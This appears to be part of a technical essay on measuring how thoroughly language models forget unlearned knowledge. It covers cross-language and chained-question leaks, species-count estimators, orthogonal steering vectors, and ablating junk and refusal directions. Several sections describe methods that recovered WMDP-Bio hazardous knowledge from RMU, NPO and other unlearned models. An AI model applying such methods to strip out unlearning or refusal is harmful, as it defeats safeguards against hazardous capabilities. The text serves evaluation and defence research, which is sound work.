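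A model can fail the forget-quality test because a route survived or because unlearning damaged the model. Unlearning in English lowered Llama 3's utility only from 0.62 to 0.60 in English, but from 0.41 to 0.28 in Hindi script. The same doubt applies to Aya 23, a model trained to be multilingual. It failed in Hindi and Chinese script but passed when both languages were written in Latin letters, and its utility fell by the largest share in the two forms it failed. Telling the two causes apart would require measuring how often the models still answer correctly about the forgotten authors in each script.

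Xiang and colleagues measured answers more directly, by using a second model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. They also found that forgetting spreads unevenly across languages. When a Qwen model had learned about the authors in Turkish, unlearning in English lowered its score on Turkish questions by 55 points, even though it could answer only 11% of the English questions before unlearning. When the model had learned about them in Chinese, unlearning in English did not change its average score on Chinese questions.

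### Seven languages through one shared part

Another experiment by Lizzo and Heck suggests that a model doesn't store a fact separately in each language, even when an unlearning method works in one language and fails in another. They used UNLEARN to find the weight directions that carry the facts in each language, then split those directions into a part shared by all the languages and a part specific to each.

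Removing the shared part made the model meet the forgetting criterion in every language, and its utility stayed high. Removing one language's remainder made the model forget in that language only and modestly reduced its utility. Each language therefore seems to need both a shared store of facts and some machinery of its own. Unlearning in all the languages but one also improved forgetting in the one left out, whichever it was, as we would expect if the languages share a store.

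So seven languages need not be seven independent routes. In the terms of Menger's theorem, each language has its own edge, but every path also runs through a shared edge, so the number of disjoint paths is one and a single cut closes them all. The test of mutual effect would instead count every language separately, because closing Hindi leaves Spanish open and closing Spanish leaves Hindi open. The larger count matters when choosing which languages to test, since any of them might still draw out the knowledge, but the smaller count is more useful for repairing the model.

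The experiment is limited as evidence about surviving routes because the same procedure defined the shared part and removed it. The experiment also describes how a model stores a fact before other unlearning methods have changed it, and those methods might break the shared store in some places and leave it intact in others.

Xiang and colleagues found that the mechanism hiding the facts is also partly shared. Using only English questions, they compared a model before and after it unlearned a different set of authors, and turned the difference into a steering vector. Because the vector came from other authors, it probably did not carry the forgotten facts. It recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in a Gemma model, and also restored some of what the models had lost in the other languages. These figures are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues tuned the steering strength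 on the forget set itself. Random vectors produced much smaller gains.

### Chains of facts

A model may fail to name the city where Ana Reyes lives and still name the continent. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this with questions that link two to four facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. They used NPO plus training on the retain set to unlearn single facts from a Llama 3.1 model. Accuracy on the single facts fell from 99.2% to 66.8%, but accuracy on chained questions that depend on them fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%.

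In a smaller model, Phi-3.5, accuracy on single facts fell from 89.1% to 36.6%, while accuracy on the chained questions rose from 81.4% to 88.5%. Accuracy on chained questions about retained facts rose even more, from 81.5% to 90.2%. The extra training had made the model better at chained questions in general, so the first rise is not evidence of an unusually large leak.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded the idea to six patterns of reasoning: the usual chain, applying a general rule to a case, ruling out alternatives, finding what two things have in common, swapping one name for another, and reasoning back from a false consequence. GPT-4o wrote 500 questions of each kind from Wikidata facts, without naming the fact that links the steps. Other language models checked that each question could be split back into the intended facts and had only one answer.

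The benchmark tests six unlearning methods on three models. Its forget quality is a different measure from TOFU's:

FQ = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before),

computed separately for each form. A value of 1 means that the model answers nothing correctly, and a negative value means that it has improved.

No form of question was always the hardest to suppress. With one method on Llama 3.1, forget quality was 59.0% on direct questions and 63.5% on ordinary chains, but only 27.6% on reasoning back from a false consequence. RMU on the same model scored 22.0% on direct questions and 81.3% on ruling out alternatives. A method that shifts the model's attention away from sensitive words scored 5.8% on direct questions and −54.8% on applying a rule. Testing only direct questions and ordinary chains could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the effect.

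Qian, Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover the answers to questions that each model had stopped answering. Two of their three methods change how someone asks the question or draws the answer, and the third rounds the model's weights. Chained questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of 54 comparisons, direct questions had the higher rate in 12, and two were ties. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1, for instance, one method recovered 42.4% of the direct answers and 56.3% of the chained ones. Many of the other differences were only a few percentage points.

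Some of that advantage may come from guessing. A continent is easier to guess than a city because there are far fewer continents, and a question that asks the model to rule out alternatives may name most of the candidates. One recovery method draws several answers and counts a success if any is right, which favors questions with few plausible answers. Running the same test on a model that had never learned the facts would show how much guessing contributes.

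A correct answer to a chained question also does not prove that the model retains the suppressed fact. The model may have learned the continent separately, or inferred it from facts it was supposed to keep. In either case the answer is still accessible, which matters for privacy, but the question does not count as a route to the suppressed fact.

### Reversed questions and the neighborhood score

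Dahal and colleagues combine several forms into a single number. For each forgotten fact in GONE, they ask paraphrased, reversed and chained questions, and compute the average share of the right answer that the model still produces:

KCS = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n.

KCS stands for Knowledge Connectivity Score, n is the number of questions, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. The change in KCS measures how much less knowledge this neighborhood of questions draws out after unlearning.

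NPO's results on Llama 3 show how an average can obscure large differences between kinds of question. Before unlearning, R was about 0.9 for every kind. Afterwards it was 0.37 for direct questions, 0.41 for paraphrases, 0.59 for chained questions and 0.79 for reversed ones. If we give the last three kinds equal weight, KCS falls from 0.90 to 0.60, but that average doesn't show that reversed questions work almost as well as before.

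Ye and colleagues' observation about unfamiliar tokens may explain why. Unlearning that Ana Reyes lives in Lima lowers the probability of "Lima". The answer to the reversed question, "Which novelist lives in Lima?", is "Ana Reyes", and training never lowered the probability of her name. Even Dahal and colleagues' own method, which reduced R to zero for direct, paraphrased and chained questions on Llama 3, left it at 0.28 for reversed ones.

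An average cannot replace a count of the forms that still work, because a model that fully answers one of the four forms of question and none of the others scores 0.25, the same as a model that produces a quarter of the answer in all four. A method can also get a good KCS by damaging the model's other knowledge. The ICU method reduced R to 0.05 or less for paraphrased and chained questions, but the share of right answers about unrelated facts dropped from 0.73 to 0.27. The scores for each form, together with the score on retained facts, would be more useful than the average alone.

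### Producing and understanding

Nearly all of these tests ask a model to produce an answer. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, an intervention left Gemma 3 able to understand French but not to write it, which is a reason to test understanding too. The model also kept its score on MMLU. The paper concludes that understanding and writing French rely on separate mechanisms, and that such interventions change what a model tends to say without removing its knowledge.

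Testing that model only on writing tasks would reveal no open forms, while adding reading tasks would reveal many. But producing and understanding French may be better described as two capabilities than as two routes to one, so evaluators need to define the capability before they count the routes to it. If the aim is to stop a model from writing French, the intervention worked, even though the model still understands the language. Comprehension should count against the intervention only if the aim is to remove knowledge of French.

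### Estimating the forms nobody has found

Every count so far covers only the forms that someone thought to try. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happened to catch. In 1984 Anne Chao proposed an estimator, which ecologists now call Chao1, that uses the rarest catches. If a survey finds S species, f₁ of them exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is

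S + f₁² / (2·f₂).

For unlearning, a species would be a form of question and a catch would be a successful attempt. Suppose testers draw questions at random from a large, varied pool, and nine forms bring out the knowledge at least once. Four succeed once, two succeed twice, and three succeed more often. The estimate is 9 + 4²/(2·2) = 13, which suggests that about four working forms are still unseen. If all nine had succeeded many times, f₁ would be zero and the estimate would be nine.

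The formula follows from a model in which the number of times each form succeeds in a test of this size has a Poisson distribution, with a mean λ that can differ between forms. The expected numbers of forms with no, one and two successes are then the sums of e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2 over all forms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most twice the product of the first and third. The expected number of unseen forms is therefore at least f₁²/(2·f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the expected numbers of forms with one and two successes. So Chao1 estimates a minimum, which equals the true total only if all forms are equally easy to find.

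With so few forms, the estimate is unstable. If one of the two forms that succeeded twice had succeeded only once, f₁ would be 5, f₂ would be 1, and the estimate would rise from 13 to 21.5. A common correction for small samples replaces the added term with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which gives 11 for the original numbers.

Letting testers choose the forms creates a larger problem. Chao1 assumes random draws, but testers start with forms that worked in earlier studies and try variations on whatever succeeds. Repeated successes with familiar forms then make the search look more complete than it is. The estimate also cannot include forms that nobody put in the pool, so a panel in English, Spanish and Italian could produce a seemingly precise total that misses Hindi.

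The estimate also depends on how testers define a form. Ecologists can usually agree on what a species is, but testers could treat Hindi in two scripts as one form or two. Finer categories split the successes into smaller groups, which tends to raise f₁ and therefore the estimate. Lucky guesses also raise f₁. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, and a single lucky success looks like a rare form. Because the formula squares f₁, a few such errors can change the estimate a great deal. It would be safer to use open-ended questions, or to count a success only when the model clearly outscores the reference model on that form over many questions.

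Software testing is a closer parallel than ecology. In fuzzing, one program feeds another many random inputs to find faults. In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed using ecology's species estimators to judge how much of the tested program's behavior remains undiscovered. These estimators suit random inputs better than inputs chosen by a tester. But many fuzzers favor variations on inputs that have already revealed something new, so the odds of finding each behavior change during the test.

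No study of unlearning seems to have used Chao1. Anyone who tried it would need to fix the pool of questions and the definition of a form in advance, then draw from the pool at random. The result would be an estimated minimum number of forms in that pool that still draw out the knowledge. Alternatively, several teams could search separately and compare how many forms only one team found with how many exactly two found. But teams that have read the same papers will tend to find the same forms, which would make the estimated number of undiscovered forms too low.

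## Counting the activation directions that produce one behavior

Someone with access to a model's internals can look for routes among its activations. Directions seem easier to count than forms of question because orthogonality is an exact test of whether two directions differ, but two orthogonal directions could still belong to the same route. One search found about 800 orthogonal steering vectors for one ordinary behavior in a small model, and it is unclear how many separate routes they represent.

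### The search

Jacob G-W (2024) describes the search in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a blog post from the MATS training program for AI safety researchers. The search used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model whose activations are vectors of 2,048 numbers. The first steering vector came from an existing method, which looks for vectors of a fixed length that change the activations at layer 16 as much as possible when added at layer 8. One of these vectors made the model answer in Python, even when the question had nothing to do with programming.

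The search then looks for other vectors with the same effect. It records the layer-16 activations on one prompt, averaged over the tokens, while the first vector is active. Then it adds a new vector r at layer 8 instead, and adjusts r by gradient descent to bring the layer-16 activations as close as possible to the recorded ones. After every step it removes the components of r along all the earlier vectors. If v₁, …, vₖ are those vectors scaled to length one, the update is

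r ← r − (r·v₁)v₁ − … − (r·vₖ)vₖ,

which keeps r orthogonal to each of them. The finished r joins the list, and the search starts again.

It produced 1,558 vectors before new ones began to shrink to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in another language such as JavaScript. Later vectors did this less reliably, and few beyond about the 1,030th produced code. Jacob G-W also compared the model's next-token probabilities at the end of a single prompt under each vector with those under the first. The difference stayed close to zero for about 700 vectors and then jumped.

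The original vector had length 7, while the new ones needed a length of about 20, which the search allowed because it set no limit. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped writing code and answered as usual.

The count also depended on how it was measured. For two other behaviors, talking like an alien species and posing science problems, few vectors gave next-token probabilities close to the first vector's. But after reading more of the answers, Jacob G-W concluded that about 800 vectors seemed to work for each of those behaviors too.

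### How one direction can pass for many

Suppose the later layers respond to just one direction, and a push of length 1 along it makes the model write code. In a space of four dimensions, let that direction be the first coordinate. Then these four vectors all work, because each has a 1 in first place:

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1).

A search could find four orthogonal steering vectors, each of length 2, in a model that has only one direction for the behavior. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) produces the same behavior with a length of only 1.

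The general rule is easy to derive. Let u be the true direction, with length one, and let n orthogonal vectors of length R each have a component of at least a along u. Dividing them by R gives n orthogonal vectors of length one. The squares of u's components along such vectors cannot add up to more than 1, the square of u's own length. Each square is at least a²/R², so

n ≤ R²/a².

In the example, R is 2 and a is 1, which allows exactly four vectors. Doubling the permitted length quadruples the possible count, even though the model hasn't changed.

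With R = 20 and a = 7, the limit is 8. For 800 vectors, a can be at most 20/√800 = 0.71, a tenth of the length of the first vector. So a single direction can explain the result only if a very small push along it is enough and most of the first vector contributed nothing to the behavior. This is possible, because the method that found the first vector searched for large changes in general and used no examples of code.

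If this explanation is right, a vector of length 0.71 that points along u should make the model write code. Some random vectors of length 20 should also work, because in 2,048 dimensions such a vector typically has a component of 0.44 along any given direction, and about one in eighteen has a component of at least 0.71 along u. If random vectors did make the model write code that often, the 800 would need no special explanation.

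Averaging the vectors gives some evidence against the simplest version of this account. The average of 20 vectors has about the same component along u as a typical single vector, while the parts that differ largely cancel. If only the push along u mattered, the average should produce code, but it did not. A commenter on the post pointed out that averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n, so the average of 20 has a length of only 4.5, and single vectors had failed even at length 7. When Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √n, they produced code again, so the vectors can be combined. But the original failure suggests that the model's response also depends on the rest of the vector, not just on whether the component along u passes a fixed threshold.

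Commenters also worked out a limit for vectors that are only nearly orthogonal. Take n vectors of length one, each with a cosine of at least δ with u and at most ε with any other. Their sum s has a component of at least nδ along u, and the square of its length is at most n + n(n − 1)ε. A component cannot be longer than the vector, so n²δ² ≤ n + n(n − 1)ε, which gives

n ≤ (1 − ε)/(δ² − ε) if ε < δ².

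For δ = 0.3, this allows 11 vectors if they are exactly orthogonal and 12 if ε is 0.01. (The formula in the original discussion is looser and allows 23.) Once ε exceeds δ², the number of vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so if δ is 0.1, a tolerance loose enough to accept typical random pairs is above δ² = 0.01 and removes the limit. A count should therefore include only exactly orthogonal vectors, as Jacob G-W's did up to rounding error.

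The limit for exactly orthogonal vectors was already known from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved it in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* and showed that some set of vectors always reaches it if the space has enough dimensions. Their search for adversarial directions uses this result. It starts from the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, and constructs as many orthogonal vectors as possible that each have the required component along it. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, the search found an average of 44.28 successful orthogonal changes per image. The changes for each image all came from a single gradient, so many working orthogonal directions can have one common source.

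The number of directions found also varied greatly with the search method. Two other methods that Tramèr and colleagues tried found averages of 1.00 and 2.58 on networks of the same basic design.

### Orthogonal at one layer, parallel at another

Another commenter steered the Qwen model with the code vectors on a harmless question about feeding a cat and compared the resulting activations at layer 16. The vectors were orthogonal at layer 8, but most of them produced nearly parallel activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. The layers in between are nonlinear, so they can map very different inputs to nearly the same output.

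That result is expected, because the search trains every vector to reproduce the same layer-16 activations. It will therefore not find a route that produces code through a different state at layer 16, so at best, the count measures how many ways there are to trigger one mechanism. For this reason, representational independence, which compares directions across layers, is a stricter test.

One way to allow for the overlap is to measure the effective dimension of the later effects. If n vectors cause equally large shifts at a later layer and every pair of shifts has cosine c, a standard measure called the participation ratio is

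n / (1 + (n − 1)c²).

For 800 vectors, the count is 800 if the shifts are orthogonal, but only 1.2 if c is 0.9. So the same vectors could count as 800 routes at one layer and about one route eight layers later.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, they trained a separate steering vector at each of the 28 layers of a Qwen model. The effect of an early layer's vector, measured at a later layer, was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained there. But by the end of the network, the effects of the 28 vectors fell into roughly three groups: those from the first 18 layers, those from the next nine, and that of the last layer alone. The first two groups were similar, with cosines of at least 0.75 between their effects, while the last layer's effect had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. Grouping the vectors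 by their final effects would give a count of two or three rather than 28.

The angle between two steering vectors is a poor predictor of whether they have the same effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. One vector, trained on a set of reasoning puzzles, did not share a direction with any of the others but still changed behavior on MMLU. In another model, vectors with cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 had no effect on behavior.

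### Why behavior cannot single out one vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that many different vectors can have the same effect. For a small push v at a given layer, the change in the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that records how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If there is a vector w that the later layers ignore, so that Jw = 0, then

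J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv.

Adding w to v leaves the output unchanged. Since w can have any length, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v, and we cannot tell which of them is the "real" one by testing the model's behavior. In the four-dimensional example, w is any vector whose first entry is zero.

The norm bound still applies. If a is the length of the part of v that affects the later layers, then at most R²/a² mutually orthogonal vectors of length R can have the same effect as v. Components that don't affect the later layers can therefore produce a large count of orthogonal vectors, but only if R is much larger than a.

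The proof treats the later layers as linear, which is only approximately true, and it requires that J map some nonzero changes in the activation to zero. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation, so it has far more rows than columns and might map no such changes to zero. As evidence that it maps many of them to zero, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations on 200 prompts vary noticeably in only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 of Qwen's 2,048. But changing an activation along a direction in which activations seldom vary may still affect the output. And if each prompt supplies one activation, the 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions in any model.

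Venkatesh and Kurapath's main experiment covers five traits, including formality and politeness. They compared the answers under a steering vector v with the answers under v + w, where w is a random vector orthogonal to v, and used other models to score the trait. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below 0.2, the conventional cutoff for a negligible difference. The scores also stayed close at several steering strengths. A larger test with 50 random directions per trait was less clear, because three of its ten averages exceeded 0.2. In a test across different kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy scoring.

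These results show that adding an extra component does little harm to steering, but not that an orthogonal vector can replace v, because v + w is not orthogonal to v. If v and w have equal length, the cosine between v and v + w is 0.71.

The model's raw output scores also suggest that its later layers respond to w. Adding w moved the next-token scores between 54% and 105% as far as v did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different comparison, in which adding w moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v changes the activation by about √2 times as much as adding w does. A model that responds equally to every direction should therefore give a ratio of about 0.71, and all five Qwen ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. The Llama ratios were lower, so in Llama the random components did have less effect than the steering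 vector.

Another experiment compared vectors from two extraction methods. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. In Llama, two vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions had almost the same effect on sentiment. We would normally expect them to push sentiment in opposite directions, so perhaps neither changed it much.

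The experiments are weaker than the paper's conclusions, but the algebra alone is a sufficient objection to counting steering vectors without further conditions.

### Redundancy or artifact?

Jacob G-W considers whether the model stores the idea of code many times over. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so features interfere with each other. Having several directions for a common feature would let the model use whichever one interferes least with other features. This predicts more vectors for more common behaviors. The next-token measure seemed to support this, with many vectors for code and few for talking like an alien. But if about 800 vectors work for each behavior, as the answers suggest, the prediction loses that support.

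Three behaviors with 800 directions each would need 2,400 dimensions if they shared none, but the model has 2,048, so the behaviors must share some of the space. Jacob G-W also doubts that redundancy alone would require anything like 800 directions.

The other main possibility is that most of the vectors are artifacts, meaning unnatural inputs that happen to push the model into the right state. Their length and their failure at length 7 both support this. But the search used only one prompt, and the vectors also worked on others. An input tailored to the quirks of one prompt probably would not work on other prompts.

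Another suggestion from the comments is that each vector promotes a different token that often appears in code, and the model then continues in the same style. A last-layer steering vector found by Sinii and colleagues works partly like this. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy. If so, the 800 vectors would have different immediate effects but would all rely on the model's ordinary ability to continue code.

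Sinii and colleagues also tried replacing their reasoning vectors with orthogonal ones at two of the middle layers, but neither replacement performed as well as the original. Orthogonal substitutes are therefore not always easy to find. But the researchers made only one attempt at each layer, and rewarding correct answers to math problems gives the search much less guidance than matching thousands of activation values.

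Most of the 800 vectors probably exist because the activation space has many dimensions and the search didn't limit their length, though the model may also have some real redundancy. Three experiments could help settle this. The first repeats the search with a limit on vector length. The second starts from a vector based on examples of code and prose. If there are only a few true directions, that vector should lie close to them and leave fewer orthogonal alternatives. The third, proposed by Jacob G-W, lets the model write code without steering and checks whether any of the 800 directions are prominent in its activations.

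### What a usable count must fix

The count depends most on the length of the vectors. The search found about 800 working vectors at a length of about 20, but none of those that Jacob G-W shortened to 7 still worked. An evaluator can limit length by setting a norm budget before the search, preferably as a multiple of the length of the shortest vector that works. Measuring that shortest length, a, would also make the norm bound useful as a test. If the search finds more than R²/a² orthogonal vectors of length R, a single direction with a fixed threshold cannot explain them all. The 800 code vectors far exceed the 8 allowed by a = 7, but the method that found the first vector fixed its length at 7, so a shorter one might have worked, which would raise the number allowed.

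The evaluator must also fix the layer where the vectors are inserted and the layer where their effects are compared. Because orthogonal vectors can have nearly identical effects in later layers, the evaluator should report the effective dimension of those effects along with the count. A search that required only the same behavior, and not the same later activations, would be better still because it could find different mechanisms.

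The measure of downstream difference also needs to be explicit. For the alien behavior, next-token probabilities on one prompt gave a small count, while reading the answers gave a large one. For a suppressed capability, the obvious measure is the gap recovered on questions not used in the search.

Finally, the count needs a baseline of random vectors of the same length. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses three kinds. It draws some vectors uniformly from all directions and some from the eight directions along which the activations vary most. It makes the third kind from the paired differences that produced the steering vector, flipping the sign of each at random before averaging them. This keeps the method of construction but largely removes the connection with the behavior, although the result can still point partly along the original vector. Several baselines are better than one because uniformly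 random directions may be too easy to beat. In the discussion of the code vectors, one commenter reported that uniformly random directions had much less effect in GPT-2 than random directions that follow the natural variation of the activations.

A low count can also be misleading. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) searched for up to 100 orthogonal adversarial directions around each of 500 images. For a network trained to resist such attacks, it found none around roughly 80% of the images when it allowed larger changes, but at least 90 around most of the rest. The zeros are consistent with gradient masking, where training makes the gradient useless for finding harmful changes that still exist. Unlearning might have the same effect, so a count of zero from a gradient-based search would not prove that no direction works. An average over many questions could also hide a split between questions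 with no directions found and questions with many.

### Applying the search to unlearned models

All the orthogonal searches so far concern ordinary behaviors or image classifiers. No one seems to have run one on an unlearned language model, although several studies have used steering vectors to recover unlearned knowledge.

*Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (2024) introduced steering as a way to recover unlearned information. Steering worked well on a broad subject, the world of Harry Potter, but less well on narrow facts. The paper attributes this to the many links between concepts in a broad subject, which steering can use to recover what the model seemed to have lost. A search for orthogonal vectors needs a working vector to start from, so it may be hard even to begin one for an isolated fact.

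The nearest result comes from Xiang and colleagues, who used a single steering vector to recover much of what Qwen and Gemma had lost. A vector they built from Chinese questions worked about as well as the one built from English questions. Whether it counts as a second route depends on the angle between the two vectors and on whether their effects merge in later layers.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that their random vectors also recovered a little of the suppressed knowledge because a large enough random push partly dilutes the signal that suppresses it. This effect could greatly inflate a count of orthogonal vectors. If one fragile mechanism hides the knowledge and almost any strong push disrupts it, the search could find hundreds of orthogonal vectors that work, and the count would measure how easily that mechanism breaks. Comparing these vectors with a baseline of random ones would test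 for this.

The vectors could also bring in knowledge from outside, as Feng and colleagues worried an optimized text string might. A steering vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers can hold about 33,000 bits, so training vectors on the right answers might store some of those answers in them. An orthogonal search should therefore derive its vectors from one set of facts and test them on another, as Xiang and colleagues did. It should also be run on the reference model.

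## Counting the mechanisms that hold a capability back

Hundreds of steering vectors may all undo unlearning by disrupting the same fragile mechanism, so it also makes sense to count the mechanisms. The natural count is the smallest number of mechanisms that someone has to disable together to recover at least τ of the gap.

This count depends on how the mechanisms combine. Suppose a model has three of them. If the capability stays hidden only while all three work, disabling any one brings it back, and the count is one. If each can hide the capability alone, disabling one or two does nothing, and the count is three. If their effects add up, and disabling them separately recovers 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of the gap, the count is one at a threshold of 0.25, two at 0.5 and three at 0.8.

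### The junk direction in RMU

A study of RMU's shallow and deep mechanisms compared Zephyr-7B's activations on hazardous questions before and after unlearning. From layer 8 onward, the activations differed sharply and were much longer after unlearning. RMU had apparently trained the model to add a large junk vector to the residual stream whenever a question touched on a hazardous topic.

The researchers estimated the direction of this vector from the average difference between the two models' activations. Ablating it made the model coherent again and recovered about 71% of the gap on WMDP-Bio and 45% on the cybersecurity questions. Biology and cybersecurity had separate junk directions, which the researchers ablated together, so the count is one per field and two for the whole model.

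The model regained its fluency more fully than its knowledge. When asked about a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a drug, the original model answered correctly and the RMU model produced gibberish. After the ablation, the model replied in good English that no such mutation was known. The researchers suspect that RMU has turned neurons that once supplied hazardous knowledge into neurons that produce junk. If so, ablating the junk would not restore the knowledge. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

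The deeper mechanism may be shallower than it seems. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ablated a different direction at each layer of the same RMU model. This raised its WMDP-Bio score from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original 64.4%. Ablating a single direction at every layer raised it only to 54.2%, probably because later layers turn the junk into other directions, which a single ablation misses. We could count one mechanism, because the junk has one source, or one for each layer where it leaves a separate trace. Counting one seems better, but under either count, the knowledge that seemed to be gone was still in the model. The same approach worked less well on NPO, where it recovered 45% of the gap and lowered the MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%. NPO may therefore not have a block that can be removed as cleanly.

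LUNAR is an even simpler case. It retrains a single weight matrix so that questions from the forget set produce activations that lead the model to say it does not know. One researcher examined a Llama 2 model that had unlearned invented legal contracts and found that the change to this matrix lay almost entirely along one direction. Removing that direction raised the model's accuracy on forget-set questions from about 5% to 100%.

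The researcher also got around the block with training that rewarded correct answers. This raised the share to 60%, mostly by changing earlier layers rather than LUNAR's matrix. The rewards carried some information about the answers, so this is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the ablation. But it shows that the number of mechanisms is only an upper limit on how many someone must disable, since a route may avoid them all.

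### Six unlearned Llama models

In August 2026, another researcher applied the RMU test to six versions of Llama 3 8B, each unlearned with a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. Ablating one direction, again based on the difference between the original and unlearned models, raised the scores of four versions.

| Method | Gap recovered | Score before ablation | Score after ablation |
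|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.64 | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| ILU-RMU | 0.61 | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| RMU | 0.57 | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| IDK-AP | 0.19 | 34.9% | 42.1% |

ILU-RMU is a version of RMU designed to survive later fine-tuning. IDK-AP trains the model to say it does not know, while protecting its answers to other questions. The other two methods, GradDiff and a version of NPO with the same protection against fine-tuning, showed no confirmed recovery.

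The controls make the positive results more convincing. Ablating random directions or a matched control direction had no significant effect, and MMLU scores barely changed, so the ablation did not simply improve the model overall. For NPO and IDK-AP, however, the table reports the best of 16 variants of the test, which biases the scores upward. IDK-AP's 7.2-point gain is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the true effect may be smaller.

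At a threshold of 0.5, one direction is enough for RMU, ILU-RMU and NPO. For the other three methods, the test does not show whether several mechanisms are at work, the search missed the right direction, or unlearning removed the knowledge. NPO's result is doubtful because the model wrote incoherent text whatever the question. WMDP-Bio is scored by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the score can rise even in a model that cannot write a sentence.

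The researcher also tested whether unlearning hides knowledge behind ordinary refusal. In many chat models, ablating one direction stops most refusals of harmful requests. Only the ILU-RMU model had such a clean direction. Ablating it cut the refusal rate from 98% to 0%, but the WMDP-Bio score did not rise, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 points. Refusal and unlearning therefore seem to be separate mechanisms in that model.

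The other five models did not allow a fair test. Ablation only partly reduced refusal in the RMU model. The IDK-AP model no longer refused any harmful requests, although the original model had refused 98% of them. The remaining three models wrote text too broken to interpret.

The multiple-choice format may also explain why the ILU-RMU score did not rise. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) argues from experiments on WMDP questions that making a model answer with a letter suppresses refusal. If so, refusal was already inactive during the test, so ablating its direction could not have raised the score. Refusal might still keep the same knowledge out of answers to open-ended questions.

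### Checking the recovered answers

A correct letter is weak evidence that a model knows the answer, so the researcher had the RMU and ILU-RMU models write out their answers and checked the reasoning. The researcher did this for questions the models got right only after the ablation and, for comparison, questions they got right both before and after it.

| Model and questions | Sound reasoning | Right letter without support | Contradictory or incoherent |
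|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, recovered | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, right throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, recovered | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, right throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If we counted only the recovered answers with sound reasoning, the gap recovered would fall from 0.57 to about 0.23 for RMU and from 0.61 to about 0.29 for ILU-RMU. Neither direction would then pass a threshold of 0.5.

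That correction is too harsh, because even the answers that were right throughout had sound reasoning only about 60% of the time. Much of the incoherence must therefore come from the unlearned models and not from the recovery. In the original Llama, only about 7% of answers were contradictory. A fairer correction divides the rate of sound reasoning among recovered answers by the rate among answers that were right throughout, which gives 0.63 for RMU and 0.78 for ILU-RMU. The gap recovered is then about 0.36 for RMU and 0.48 for ILU-RMU. The samples were small (the percentages are consistent with about 30 answers in each row), so a few answers could change these figures considerably. The audit is still a good reason to require written answers before counting a mechanism as disabled.

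### Why one direction can undo so much

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on how activations vary. They analyzed a Llama 3.1 model's activations on forget-set text and ranked directions by how much the activations varied along each. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along those directions, and retraining the model on part of the forget set often reversed more than 90% of the change. Changes along the minor directions were much harder to reverse.

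Their theory treats training as approximately linear. After T steps of retraining, the share of the change that has been reversed along a direction with variance σ² is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where c is a positive constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change along it. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses only 3%.

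This suggests that unlearning might be harder to reverse if it changed the minor directions instead. That modification barely helped on its own. After retraining, a model treated with RMU scored 54.6% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and one treated with the modified RMU scored 53.9%. Combining the modification with another method, which filters dominant directions out of the training updates, worked better and lowered the score after retraining from 50.5% to 43.3%. But a change that is harder to reverse could still be blocking the knowledge without removing more of it.

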